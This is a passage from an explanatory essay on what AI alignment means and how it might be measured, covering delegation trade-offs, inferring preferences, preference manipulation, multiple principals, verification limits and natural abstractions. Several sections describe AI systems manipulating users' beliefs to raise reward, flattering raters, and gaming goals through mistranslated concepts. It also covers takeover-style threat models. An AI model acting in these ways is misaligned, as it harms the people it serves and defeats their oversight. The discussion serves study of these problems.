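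Greater reach can also make delegation worse. Suppose Ana has to get a theatre company to a festival. If she buys ordinary tickets herself, the result is worth 3 to her. An assistant with access to wholesalers could charter a whole carriage. With probability 0.6 it gets her a deal worth 10. Otherwise it takes a commission from an unreliable supplier, and she loses 5. Delegating is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4

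so she should delegate. Now suppose the supplier's contract has a penalty clause, so that failure costs her 10. The calculation becomes

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

and she should buy the tickets herself. The answer changes once failure costs more than 7.5. The assistant is just as willing to take a commission in both cases, so its values are no closer to hers in the first than in the second. An assistant that shared all her values but could buy only ordinary tickets would be worth 3, which makes it a worse choice than the corruptible one in the first case and a better choice in the second.

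The options available to an agent can matter more than whether it is hostile. Herrmann and colleagues observe that a principal may do better by delegating to an agent that tries to minimise her payoff, if the agent's worst option for her is better than her own best one. Conversely, she may have reason to keep a perfectly trustworthy agent out of a decision if involving it would lead to more dangerous problems.

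The range of problems is hardest to limit when people consider handing over the management of AI itself. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes "full deference" as trusting AI systems with everything, without the means to contain them if they turn out to be seriously misaligned, as opposed to deferring on some tasks while keeping control over others. It says that even full deference should leave humans in charge of long-run questions of value, such as how to govern the Earth, so it is narrower than universal delegation. But the systems would have to develop their successors and deal with threats that nobody can list beforehand. Redwood Research hopes that they needn't be perfect at the start, provided they are aligned, competent and wise enough to make each later generation more so. We can't justify such delegation by averaging over a known set of problems, since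 early choices help determine the later problems.

### Aligned enough for what?

The strict condition, that Ana should be willing to delegate every problem to an agent, is too strong to define alignment. It would exclude the devoted assistant, which wants only what Ana wants but has an out-of-date travel profile. For agents that are certain of their own beliefs and values, the definition comes close to requiring identical judgement about facts as well as goals. An agent might therefore fail it because its timetable is wrong rather than because its values are, and the purpose of separating alignment from capability was to distinguish these two kinds of failure.

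The strict condition also depends on Ana's opinion of the agent, because the expectations in it are hers. Suppose she believes the agent is the one that bets correctly in both states, but it is the one that loses every bet. She expects to gain 1 by delegating and will lose 1. If willingness to delegate defined alignment, a fraudster could become aligned with her by winning her confidence. We could use a better-informed observer's probabilities instead, but then we could no longer use the condition to determine what Ana has reason to do, given what she knows.

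Context-specific delegation is even less suitable as a definition of alignment, since it can favour an enemy with good options over a friend with poor ones. Herrmann and colleagues don't propose it as a definition. They use value alignment as an input when calculating whether an AI is "aligned enough for a given context". That question is more useful to Ana than how aligned the agent is, but answering it assumes that the agent's values can be compared with hers.

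We can still measure alignment within the framework by holding beliefs and reach fixed and calculating how much the principal loses through the difference in values alone. In the example with the distorted values, that loss is 2.33 − 1.92, or about 0.42. For Ana's travel, suppose the train has seats on a share p of days and the other two options are always available. With her usual assistant, she loses 1 whenever the train is full, an average of 1 − p per trip. With the rival assistant, which puts the flight first, she loses 1 whenever the train has seats, an average of p. If p is 0.9, the average losses are 0.1 and 0.9.

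The similarity measures did not specify how to choose the weights. Here the weights come from the problems Ana expects to face. She has to determine these problems independently of each assistant's abilities, because otherwise greater skill would again be mistaken for closer values.

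## Preferences that are hidden, changing or divided

The measures so far use numbers we assigned to Ana's preferences. A real assistant has to infer her preferences from what she does. They may also change, sometimes because of the assistant. An assistant that works for a family or a company has to deal with several people's preferences.

### Three explanations of a train ticket

Suppose Ana always takes the train. Three explanations predict the same bookings. The obvious one is that she likes the train and chooses well. She might instead hate the train and reliably pick whatever she likes least, or she might not care how she travels and take the train out of habit.

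Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this into a theorem. They describe a person by a reward function R, which rates each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the policy π has to find R from

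p(R) = π

This is one equation with two unknowns. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function satisfies it for some planner, because a planner p can produce π whatever the reward function is. R_π is the reward function that gives 1 to whatever Ana actually does and 0 to everything else. The last column of the table uses the similarity measure of Sourbut and colleagues to score an assistant that values the train at 1 and the other trips at 0.

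| Explanation | Ana's reward function | Ana's planner | Assistant's alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants the train | R_π | Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 |
| She wants to avoid the train | −R_π | Takes the action with the lowest reward | 0 |
| She wants nothing | 0 | Follows π regardless | 0.50 |

Watching Ana for longer doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation, including days when the train is full. If an assistant has to act on this evidence alone, then whatever it does, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes its loss at least half the largest loss possible. With only two trips to choose from, the assistant can limit the loss to half the maximum by tossing a coin.

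### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several theories fit the evidence, we usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program that describes Ana's planner and her reward function can produce her policy in one more short step, by applying the planner to the reward function. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of her policy. The three explanations in the table, including "she does π and wants nothing", consist of little more than that description, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be.

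We also can't use simplicity to tell what Ana wants from what she wants to avoid. If we put a minus sign in front of both the reward function and the planner in the correct account of her preferences and mistakes, the two signs cancel. The new account predicts the same behaviour, and its program is hardly any longer.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language that expresses the correct explanation in a single symbol. The result therefore holds only for languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a list, can be written as short programs. For these languages, Armstrong and Mindermann show that the result still holds if we also count a program's running time, and that counting only the complexity of the planner or only that of the reward function doesn't help.

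They argue, but don't prove, that the explanation we would accept is more complex than these degenerate ones. One reason is that it has to include the size of every bias. In one cited experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation would have to include such details and also separate the buyers' mistakes from their tastes. People disagree about which is which, both between and within cultures, and one person may judge differently on different occasions.

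### What an assumption about mistakes restores

To get further, we have to assume something about how people go wrong. A common assumption is that they choose better options more often but sometimes slip:

P(a) ∝ exp(β · u(a)), with β > 0

Suppose that in 100 bookings with every option available, Ana chooses the train 60 times, the flight 30 times and the car 10 times. The gap between two utilities is then the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies, divided by β. In units where β is 1, the train is ln 2, or about 0.69, better than the flight, and the flight is ln 3, or about 1.10, better than the car. This assumption lets us recover a whole utility function, up to a change of units, and rule out the idea that Ana hates trains. We can do this only because she sometimes slips. If she had taken the train all 100 times, we could infer that she strongly prefers it, but not whether she prefers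 the flight to the car.

The assumption fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose the website preselects the flight, and Ana overlooked this on 20 of the 100 occasions. In that case she deliberately chose the train 60 times, the flight 10 times and the car 10 times, so she likes the flight and the car equally, and the train is about 1.79 better than either. The same 100 bookings support both accounts of her preferences.

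Someone who knows about this bias can correct for it, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite work that infers particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, together with the preferences. But we can't tell from Ana's behaviour alone which parts of it count as bias. If she booked fewer flights after we removed the preselection, we would learn that it affects her choices, but not that it misleads her, because she may be happy to take whatever the website recommends. Armstrong and Mindermann call the premises needed to decide this "normative assumptions", and argue that people must share many of them, since they often agree about what others want and where others go wrong.

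It may help to look at how a person reaches a decision. In one example, a poker player with a strong hand calls a bet. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and think from his confident manner that she probably will. If we could read her reasoning as a program, we might see whether she called because she expected to win or to lose. But quantities in a brain have no labels, so we would first have to know which one, if any, was her estimate of her chance of winning.

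### Changing what Ana wants

An assistant that aims to satisfy Ana's wishes can succeed by getting her what she wants, or by getting her to want what it can easily provide. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this second possibility. Their model adds to the usual state of the world, s, a cognitive state of the person, θ, which covers anything that affects her evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's action a can change both:

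T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Each cognitive state has its own reward function R_θ, so different versions of the same person can rate the same action differently.

In an example adapted from theirs, an app can either leave Ana alone each morning or send her conspiracy theories. If it sends them, she believes them by the next morning. If it leaves her alone, she is her usual self by the next morning, whatever she believed before.

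| Ana's evaluation | App leaves her alone | App sends theories |
|---|---|---|
| As her usual self | 10 | −100 |
| As a believer | −100 | 100 |

Suppose she starts as her usual self. We can judge what the app does over three mornings by her initial preferences, her preferences each morning, or her final preferences.

| Preferences used | Total if app leaves her alone | Total if app always sends theories |
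|---|---|---|
| Initial | 30 | −300 |
| Current each morning | 30 | 100 |
| Final | 30 | 300 |

Judging the app by Ana's current preferences rewards it for converting her. Compared with leaving her alone, the app loses 110 on the first morning and gains 90 every morning after that, so three mornings are enough for it to come out ahead. Judging by her final preferences is worse, because the objections she had before she changed no longer count. The app would convert her even if it had only one morning, since she would rate that morning at 100 once converted.

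Her initial preferences protect her here, but they can also prevent useful change. Suppose the app is a fitness coach instead, and all the numbers stay the same. Ana is tired and doesn't want to be nudged off the sofa, but once she has exercised she is glad of the nudges and wants more. An assistant that followed her initial preferences would leave her on the sofa permanently. And if Ana had already believed the theories when the first app started, her initial preferences would have required it to keep sending them, and to persuade her again if she ever stopped believing. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

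Serving a person's initial preferences doesn't always discourage an assistant from influencing them either. In an example taken from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes.

Carroll and colleagues think each of these objectives resembles one that existing systems already optimise. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to optimising for current preferences. Training language models on people's ratings of finished answers resembles optimising for final preferences, which may help to explain why these models flatter their users. Learning a reward function once and then maximising it over long conversations resembles optimising for initial preferences.

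None of the other five objectives in the paper solves the problem. A system that considers only its next step has no reason to convert Ana, since the benefits come later. But it has a reason to show her clickbait, which pleases her now and reduces her trust later. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if every version of her that could arise would rate it at least as highly as the system doing nothing. In both the conspiracy and coach cases, the only policy it allows is doing nothing.

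The two cases have identical numbers, so no rule that uses only those numbers can forbid the conspiracy theories and allow the nudges. I think alignment can still be defined, because "aligned with Ana as she was on Monday" is as exact as before. Carroll and colleagues prove that once we choose how to weigh her different selves, we can rewrite the problem as one with a single fixed reward function, provided the system keeps a record of the past. But we still need a reason for that choice, and Ana might be able to supply one. If she hired the coach to nag her but never asked anyone to change her beliefs, her preferences about how her preferences should change separate the two cases. The model doesn't explicitly represent these preferences, which Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation, and the app might change them too.

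We may not even be able to tell from Ana's behaviour whether her preferences have changed. After a month of conspiracy theories, she may have new preferences and be pursuing them well, or she may have kept her old ones while the app impaired her judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a system overrides a person's preferences when it puts her in a situation where her own actions serve them poorly. But because people make mistakes, an assistant that trusted its estimate of her preferences might then do best by taking her decisions away from her.

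### Several principals

Most systems affect many people, who want different things. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, measure misalignment in a whole population, one "problem area" at a time. Each agent has at most one goal per area and a weight w from 0 to 1 for how much it cares about that area. Every pair of goals has a conflict value c, from 0 for fully compatible to 1 for mutually exclusive. A pair's score in an area is

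c · √(w₁ · w₂)

and the population's score is the average over all pairs. The overall score is the average over areas.

One of their case studies has three agents: a shop, a customer and the shop's recommender system. For food, the customer wants convenience at a low price (weight 0.8), the shop wants profit (0.9), and the system maximises the value of the basket (1). For household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse buying (0.6), the shop wants to clear its stock (0.7), and the system again maximises the value of the basket (1).

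| Pair | Conflict over food | Score | Conflict over household goods | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and shop | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Customer and system | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Shop and system | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Average | | 0.09 | | 0.42 |

The overall misalignment score of 0.26 is of little use to the customer, because the system suits her well when she buys groceries and badly when she buys discounted decorations late at night. The scores by area are more useful, and they show how two agents can be aligned on one subject and opposed on another.

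The overall score also depends on how we divide life into areas. In another case study, a self-driving car and a pedestrian both want to avoid eight kinds of traffic incident, but may disagree about how. If they conflict completely in every area, the formula gives 0.70 for collisions with pedestrians, which matter greatly to at least one of them. Averaging in the other seven areas, which matter much less to the pedestrian, lowers the score to 0.21. Kierans and colleagues notice this effect in their simulation. The score also depends on the number of people. Two people with incompatible goals score 1 if both care fully about them, but a large population split evenly between the same two goals scores about ½, because half of its pairs agree.

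The measure treats every agent alike and leaves out power, an omission LaCroix focuses on. He describes misalignment as varying along three axes: whether the system's objective captures what the principal wants, how much the principal can know about the system, and who the principals are. Improvement on one axis doesn't guarantee improvement on another. For household goods, the recommender's misalignment is 0.25 with the shop and 0.70 with the customer, and neither figure is more correct.

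Who counts as a principal may depend on who has the power to correct the system. LaCroix's example is predictive policing systems, which are trained on biased records of past arrests. The communities most affected have the least chance of changing these systems, so in practice they aren't treated as principals. He concludes that alignment is mainly a question of governance, of whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs. This is a good reason to report a separate score for each affected group, but we would still need a way to choose whose score to improve when we can't improve them all.

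Aligning the system with the group as a whole may not avoid this choice. Suppose Ana, Ben and their colleague Carla have to travel together. Ana ranks the options train, flight, car; Ben ranks them flight, car, train; and Carla ranks them car, train, flight. Two of the three prefer the train to the flight, two prefer the flight to the car, and two prefer the car to the train. The majority's preferences are circular, so there is no utility function for the similarity measures to compare. We could add up the three travellers' utilities instead, but we would first have to decide how to compare their units.

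### What nobody can check

Even if Ana's preferences are known, fixed and hers alone, it can be impossible to check whether an assistant will always act on them. Großmann reports several such results. According to his account, Agarwal (2026) shows that checking whether a system satisfies a non-trivial alignment property on every possible input is undecidable if the system can run any program, and NP-hard if it is a simple feed-forward neural network. Yao (2025) identifies settings in which checking a strict safety requirement is coNP-complete. Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) show that, for sufficiently expressive systems, no general method can decide at the time of acting whether an action will cause harm.

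"Undecidable" means that no procedure gives the right answer in every case. Suppose an assistant runs a program in the background, booking trains while the program runs and a car once it finishes. To know whether Ana will ever end up in a car, we have to know whether the program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program. NP-hardness is a milder obstacle. A fast method that always solved an NP-hard problem would also solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and coNP-complete problems are hard in much the same way.

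These results depend on demanding assumptions. A method must work in the worst case as well as the typical one, and it must give certainty over a whole range of inputs. The undecidability results also assume unlimited memory, which no real computer has. An assistant that can only choose from a short list of approved bookings may be easy to check, and Großmann accepts that narrow problems like this are solvable.

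I think such results count only against testing for alignment, not against the definition of it. A program either finishes or it doesn't, even if nobody can find out which, and in the same way Ana's assistant either will or won't book a car. The proofs need an exact definition of alignment, because we can't show that a property is undecidable without first defining it. They therefore don't support Großmann's separate complaint that the target is underspecified.

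Armstrong and Mindermann's result is more troubling for the definition. Even an observer with unlimited computing power who knew everything Ana would ever do couldn't deduce from her behaviour what she wants. If nothing else about her determines what she wants, there may be no fact for an assistant to match. Her reasoning may determine it, or our shared assumptions about people may. If it depends on those assumptions, "aligned with what Ana wants" is only as definite as they are.

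Ana can also get useful evidence that falls short of proof. If her assistant booked a car on one day in ten, it would have only about a 4% chance of making thirty train bookings in a row. Thirty such bookings are good evidence that it rarely books cars on days like those, but little evidence about what it does on different kinds of days. Großmann reports that Agarwal proves a general version of this limit, which is that a finite number of observations usually isn't enough to certify an alignment property over an unlimited range of inputs.

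### Roles and fair procedures

One response to these difficulties is to stop treating preferences as the target. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, whom Großmann cites for the view that preferences only partly represent human values, propose that AI systems follow the norms of their role. A travel agent, for example, might be expected to book what the client asks for, disclose any commission, and check before spending more than usual. An assistant can follow these norms without knowing whether Ana loves trains or takes them from habit.

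Roles also distinguish the two cases that had the same numbers. A fitness coach may nag a client who hired it to do so, but a news app has no such permission to change its user's beliefs. This seems to me the best argument for the proposal, because roles capture a difference that the rewards left out.

Someone still has to define the norms, and the definitions tend to refer back to preferences. "Book what the client asks for" doesn't cover a full train, and a sensible rule for that case would probably be to find the closest thing to what she wants. Norms can also conflict, and the industry that writes them may do so to suit itself. An assistant could also follow every rule of its role while hoping that Ana misses her meeting. It would then be aligned with the role but not with her, and the difference would matter in situations the rules didn't cover.

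Gabriel and Keeling (2025), as Großmann describes their view, would instead align AI with principles that come out of a fair process. Even a small group can find it hard to say which process is fair. Ana, Ben and Carla might agree to vote on two options at a time, with the winner facing the remaining option. Each vote is fair, but whoever sets the order decides how they travel. If they begin with train against flight, the train wins and then loses to the car. Beginning with flight against car puts them on the train, and beginning with car against train puts them on the flight.

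They could draw lots for the order, or decide that Ben's fear of trains should count for more than Ana's mild liking for them. A larger group would also have to settle who may take part, whether people who aren't yet born need someone to represent them, and how often to reconsider the principles. If AI systems help the participants form their views, a fair procedure also needs a rule about which kinds of influence are acceptable. Without one, the systems could help choose the principles they will have to follow.

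## What makes a concept natural, and when two minds share it

A rule such as "check with the client before spending more than usual" works only if the assistant means the same thing by "client" and "spending" as Ana does. Examples alone can't guarantee this, because any finite set of them fits infinitely many concepts.

### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in the 1950s with an invented colour. A thing is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen date, say the start of 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", but the two claims differ on the colour of the emeralds that miners will dig up in 2031. Similarly, an assistant that has seen Ana take the train every week could conclude that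 she likes trains, or that she likes trains until 2030 and cars afterwards.

If any grouping counts as a feature, every two objects share the same number of features, so counting shared features doesn't help us group them. Four objects form 16 possible groups (including the empty one), and any two of the four appear together in exactly four of them. By this count, an emerald has as much in common with a hammer as with another emerald. A learner therefore has to rank categories before it can learn anything from examples.

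The philosopher David Lewis argued that how natural a property is depends on the world, not on anyone's language. In his account, some properties, such as mass and charge, are perfectly natural, and things that share them really resemble each other. The longer another property's definition in terms of these, the less natural it is, so green is more natural than grue. But this ranking doesn't explain how a learner would find it. People had the concept of a tree long before they had physics, and a definition of "train" in terms of mass and charge would be extremely long.

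Another option is to prefer the category with the shortest description. This seems to favour green over grue, whose definition mentions a date. Goodman responded by defining *bleen* as blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise. People who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" with a date, as grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise. Program length, which Armstrong and Mindermann used to compare explanations of behaviour, depends on the choice of language in the same way. Switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes it by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translating program. That hardly matters for very long descriptions, but green and grue differ by only a few symbols.

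We could also prefer concepts that help with prediction. *Apple* is a good concept because knowing that something is an apple tells us about its taste, weight and seeds. It also saves effort. As *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) points out, describing an apple atom by atom would take about 10²⁵ numbers, but a handful, such as its position and momentum, is often enough. Still, grue has predicted exactly as well as green so far, so a learner needs some prior expectation about which regularities will continue. Predictive usefulness helps more in choosing between concepts once learners agree about what to expect and differ only in the concepts they use to predict it.

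### Three claims in one hypothesis

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis concerns this second situation. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he divides it into three claims.

*Abstractability* is the claim that, for most physical systems, everything relevant far away fits into a summary much smaller than a full description of the system. A gear contains many atoms, but only its angle of rotation matters to the rest of the gearbox. If balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, chaos soon wipes out all useful information about where each one started, leaving only the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box.

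*Human-compatibility* is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. *Convergence* is the claim that a wide variety of other learners come to use approximately the same summaries.

Any of these claims could be false even if the others are true. The world might have compact summaries that people miss because rough substitutes serve them well enough. Or people might use good summaries while a machine with different senses and a different design finds others that work equally well. Wentworth considers the first two claims empirical and hopes that much of the third can be proved mathematically. The introductory site AISafety.info stresses that the whole hypothesis is strong, since it is supposed to cover aliens and superintelligent machines, and that nobody has data on generally superhuman systems.

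### A thousand flips

The best mathematical result so far concerns latent variables, which are quantities that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent variable Λ natural over two observations X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions. Under *mediation*, the observations are independent once we know Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

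Under *redundancy*, either observation is enough to work out Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Suppose Ana has a bent coin and considers every chance of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times. Let X₁ be the first 500 results and X₂ the last 500. Before she starts, she gives heads a probability of 50% on flip 501. If 350 of the first 500 flips are heads, she raises this to 351/502, or about 70%, so X₁ and X₂ are not independent. But if she already knew that the coin's bias towards heads was 0.7, she would learn nothing more about X₂ from X₁. The bias therefore meets the mediation condition. She can also estimate the bias from either X₁ or X₂ alone, with a typical error of about 0.02, so redundancy holds approximately.

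It can't hold exactly, because 500 flips give only an estimate of the bias. Ana could round the bias. Coarser rounding makes the rounded number easier to recover from one half, but it also leaves the two halves more dependent on each other once she knows that number.

Other facts about the flips meet only one of the conditions, or neither:

| Candidate | Makes the halves independent | Recoverable from either half |
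|---|---|---|
| The coin's bias | Yes | Approximately |
| The side that comes up more often overall | No | Usually |
| A full record of the first half | Yes | No |
| The result of the first flip | No | No |

Wentworth and Lorell's standard physical example is a gas at equilibrium. We can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk gives no further information about a distant one.

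### When one model translates into another

Suppose Ana and her assistant each have a model of the coin, perhaps with very different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both models give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂, and that each agent's latent makes X₁ and X₂ independent. The agents must also divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂ in the same way. Ana can then be sure that her latent is a function of whatever latent the assistant uses if and only if hers is natural.

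Naturalness is enough because the assistant's latent must contain all the information that the two halves share, and this includes Ana's latent, which she can work out from either half alone. Nothing weaker is enough because the assistant might use a full record of either half as its latent, since the halves are independent given either one. If Ana's latent is a function of whatever latent the assistant picks, it must therefore be a function of each half, which is the redundancy condition. If both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other.

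The result survives small errors. We can measure Ana's remaining uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Let ε_med measure how far the assistant's latent falls short of making the observations independent, and let ε_red be the uncertainty about Ana's latent that remains after seeing only one of them. Then the uncertainty about her latent, given the assistant's, is at most

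ε_med + 2ε_red

Wentworth and Lorell work this out for two batches of 1,000 flips. Suppose Ana tracks only which side came up more often in the first batch, while the assistant tracks the coin's bias. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Ana's answer, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The batches are exactly independent given the bias, so knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about her answer.

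This theorem doesn't solve Goodman's problem, because it applies only when two models make the same predictions, and an assistant that expects the coin to change its behaviour in 2030 makes different predictions from Ana's. Wentworth and Lorell start from a different puzzle, from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, which is that two models can make the same predictions with completely different internal workings. Their answer also covers only cases where a natural latent exists, and often none does. An exact natural latent requires some quantity that each observation determines with certainty and that accounts for everything the observations have in common.

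### What preferences are about

Alignment needs translation because people's preferences are about things as they conceive them. Wentworth calls the resulting difficulty the pointers problem. In *The Pointers Problem*, he observes that people value trees, cars and each other's happiness, which are all latent variables that people infer from the light and sound that reach them. For example, Ana wants Ben to be happy, not just to look happy to her, and she may want this even if she never finds out whether he is. An assistant that showed her pictures of possible futures and copied her rankings might learn to keep Ben's misery out of the pictures rather than to make him happy.

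Some of what Ana values may not exist. If she cares about the happiness of a ghost at the station, the assistant has to choose between her model of the world, which makes bad predictions, and its own, in which part of her utility function refers to nothing. Wentworth accepts that some concepts have no counterpart in the world, but he thinks others, such as "tree", do have one, because even an alien could notice that studying one tree helps to predict the next.

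Measures of distance between utility functions require both functions to apply to the same list of outcomes. Suppose Ana cares only about whether a trip is comfortable. Her assistant lacks that concept, describes trips by noise and seat width, and values quiet. We can't calculate an alignment score until we translate "comfortable" into the assistant's terms. The table shows the scores under two translations, using the similarity measure of Sourbut and colleagues with equal weights.

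| Trip | Assistant's value | Ana's value if "comfortable" means quiet | Ana's value if it means a wide seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, wide seat | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quiet, narrow seat | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Loud, wide seat | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Loud, narrow seat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alignment with Ana | | 1 | 0.29 |

If every trip so far has been either quiet with a wide seat or loud with a narrow one, both translations fit everything Ana has said about comfort. A natural latent would help here. Suppose comfort is what links Ana's remarks during a trip with how well she sleeps afterwards, and that either alone is enough to tell whether she was comfortable. Then any assistant that predicts both as she does, and has a latent that explains the link between them, must have the information to work out whether she was comfortable.

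### When translation fails

Suppose the assistant's closest match to "Ana has arrived" is "Ana's phone has arrived", and the two have coincided on every trip so far. An assistant that only books trains may never do harm with this concept. But if it searches hard for the cheapest way to achieve its goal, it will find that sending the phone by courier costs less than a train ticket.

Wentworth uses failures of this kind to reconstruct the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he guesses that most of their disagreement comes from Yudkowsky basically rejecting the natural abstraction hypothesis. He then considers what this would mean for an AI system much more powerful than people, taking the extreme case in which no faithful translation of human concepts would fit in the system.

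If an AI system's concepts had no translation into human ones, nobody could give it human values or get it to follow instructions reliably, because it couldn't represent what the words mean. If it wanted to keep humans around, it would apply its own concept of "humans", and might replace us with something that also fits that concept but takes fewer resources. Researchers who looked inside it would find only rough correlations with human concepts, which would break down in new situations. More capable systems would have even stranger concepts. In a less extreme version, a translation exists but is very long, so people would have to specify the system's goals with enormous precision. Wentworth writes that if the natural abstraction hypothesis failed, a 99% chance of doom would seem reasonable to him. He puts the probability that Yudkowsky is right on this point at perhaps 10–20%.

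Yudkowsky's reply in the comments is less sweeping than the reconstruction. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI system. He expects more mismatch in concepts that concern possible actions, and the most in concepts whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings. He puts human values in this last group, along with "easy to understand", which may correspond to nothing in a system that never experiences effort. He also suspects that more of the disagreement is about whether machine learning can reliably make a system pursue a chosen goal, even when the system has the right concept. Wentworth answered that he doesn't expect present training methods to do this either.

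So the dispute is about whether the concepts an AI system would share with us include the ones we need for stating goals. A list of other shared concepts won't settle it.

### Midpoints and gaps

Critics of the natural abstraction programme have argued that its theorems support its main claims less than they appear to. They object, among other things, that a natural latent depends on how we divide up the world. Suppose Ana and Ben travel together along a railway, either to a town 100 km east or to one 100 km west. Each then wanders a few kilometres along the line, independently and with the same normally distributed spread. We can infer the town from either person's position, and given the town their positions are independent. The town is therefore a natural latent, apart from a negligible error. But we could also describe the situation by the midpoint between them and the gap between them.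 The gap gives no information about the town, and it is already independent of the midpoint, so there is no dependence between the two for a latent to explain.

Wentworth replies that the physical world strongly favours dividing things up by location, because influences spread from place to place, and agents receive information in local pieces and do not sense midpoints. The critics are not convinced, since physicists often find it natural to describe particles by their centre of mass and the distances from it. The 2025 theorem leaves the issue open, because it assumes the two agents agree on a division.

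A related problem is a version of grue. Any patch of a spinning gear reveals both the gear's speed and its temperature. But speed times temperature and speed divided by temperature carry the same information as the original pair, so a theorem about information gives no reason to choose one pair over the other. A defender could reply that other observations distinguish the pairs, since the surrounding air shares the gear's temperature but not its speed. The reply seems right in this case, but it means that a concept's naturalness depends on a learner's whole range of experience.

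The critics also object that information is not always usable. A well-encrypted file contains all the information in the original, but nobody can read it in practice without the key. Similarly, Ana's concept might be a function of the assistant's latent that no one could ever compute. Wentworth accepts this. The objection weakens any practical promise of translation, because the theorem guarantees that a function exists but not that it is short or easy to find.

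Early results in the programme also dealt with infinite distances, although useful concepts apply at finite ones. For example, a gear's rotation matters to someone standing beside it but not to anyone in another galaxy. Wentworth accepted this criticism too, and the error bounds of the 2025 theorem partly answer it. A larger remaining gap is that the theorem describes what follows if an agent has a natural latent, but not which learners will acquire one. Wentworth and Lorell argue only informally that systems with limited capacity will tend to acquire one, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that links one observation to the other. We have to look at real learners to find out whether they do.

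### Do trained networks agree?

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation. The numbers mean different things in different networks, so researchers compare the patterns they form, for example by checking whether two photographs that one network represents similarly are also represented similarly by another. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes an early result from computer vision which suggested that successful models are all alike, while unsuccessful ones fail in different ways. Huh and colleagues went further in 2024 with the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which is that networks converge on one shared statistical model of reality as they grow, even if some are trained on pictures and others on text.

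*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that part of the evidence for this came from faulty measurement. Many similarity scores rise with the length of the lists, even for networks whose representations are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. With 24 layers in each network, that is the best of 576 scores, some of which will be high by luck.

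Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the inputs of one network, so that a picture of a dog given to one network might be paired with a caption for a bridge given to the other. They repeated this many times and counted only similarity above what the shuffled pairings usually produced. After this correction, most of the convergence disappeared from global measures, which compare the overall arrangement of all the inputs. But networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text still tended to place the same inputs closest to a given one, though not at the same distances.

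*Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) reports the same pattern for two different designs of language model. Global similarity may come more from design than from learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models scored 0.864 on a common measure of global similarity and trained ones 0.612, so training had made the models less alike. The trained models were alike mainly in how they processed a question, before they began to settle on an answer, and they were most alike on the hard problems where their reasoning failed.

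These results give some support to the convergence claim. If networks place the same things near each other, they probably group many things in similar ways. But this doesn't show that the groups come from the structure of the world. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that networks for pictures and three-dimensional shapes move towards the neighbourhoods found in language models more than language models move towards theirs. This could be because language already captures the most compact way of describing the world, or because the training data reflects what people choose to photograph and record. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) likewise objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similarities between networks.

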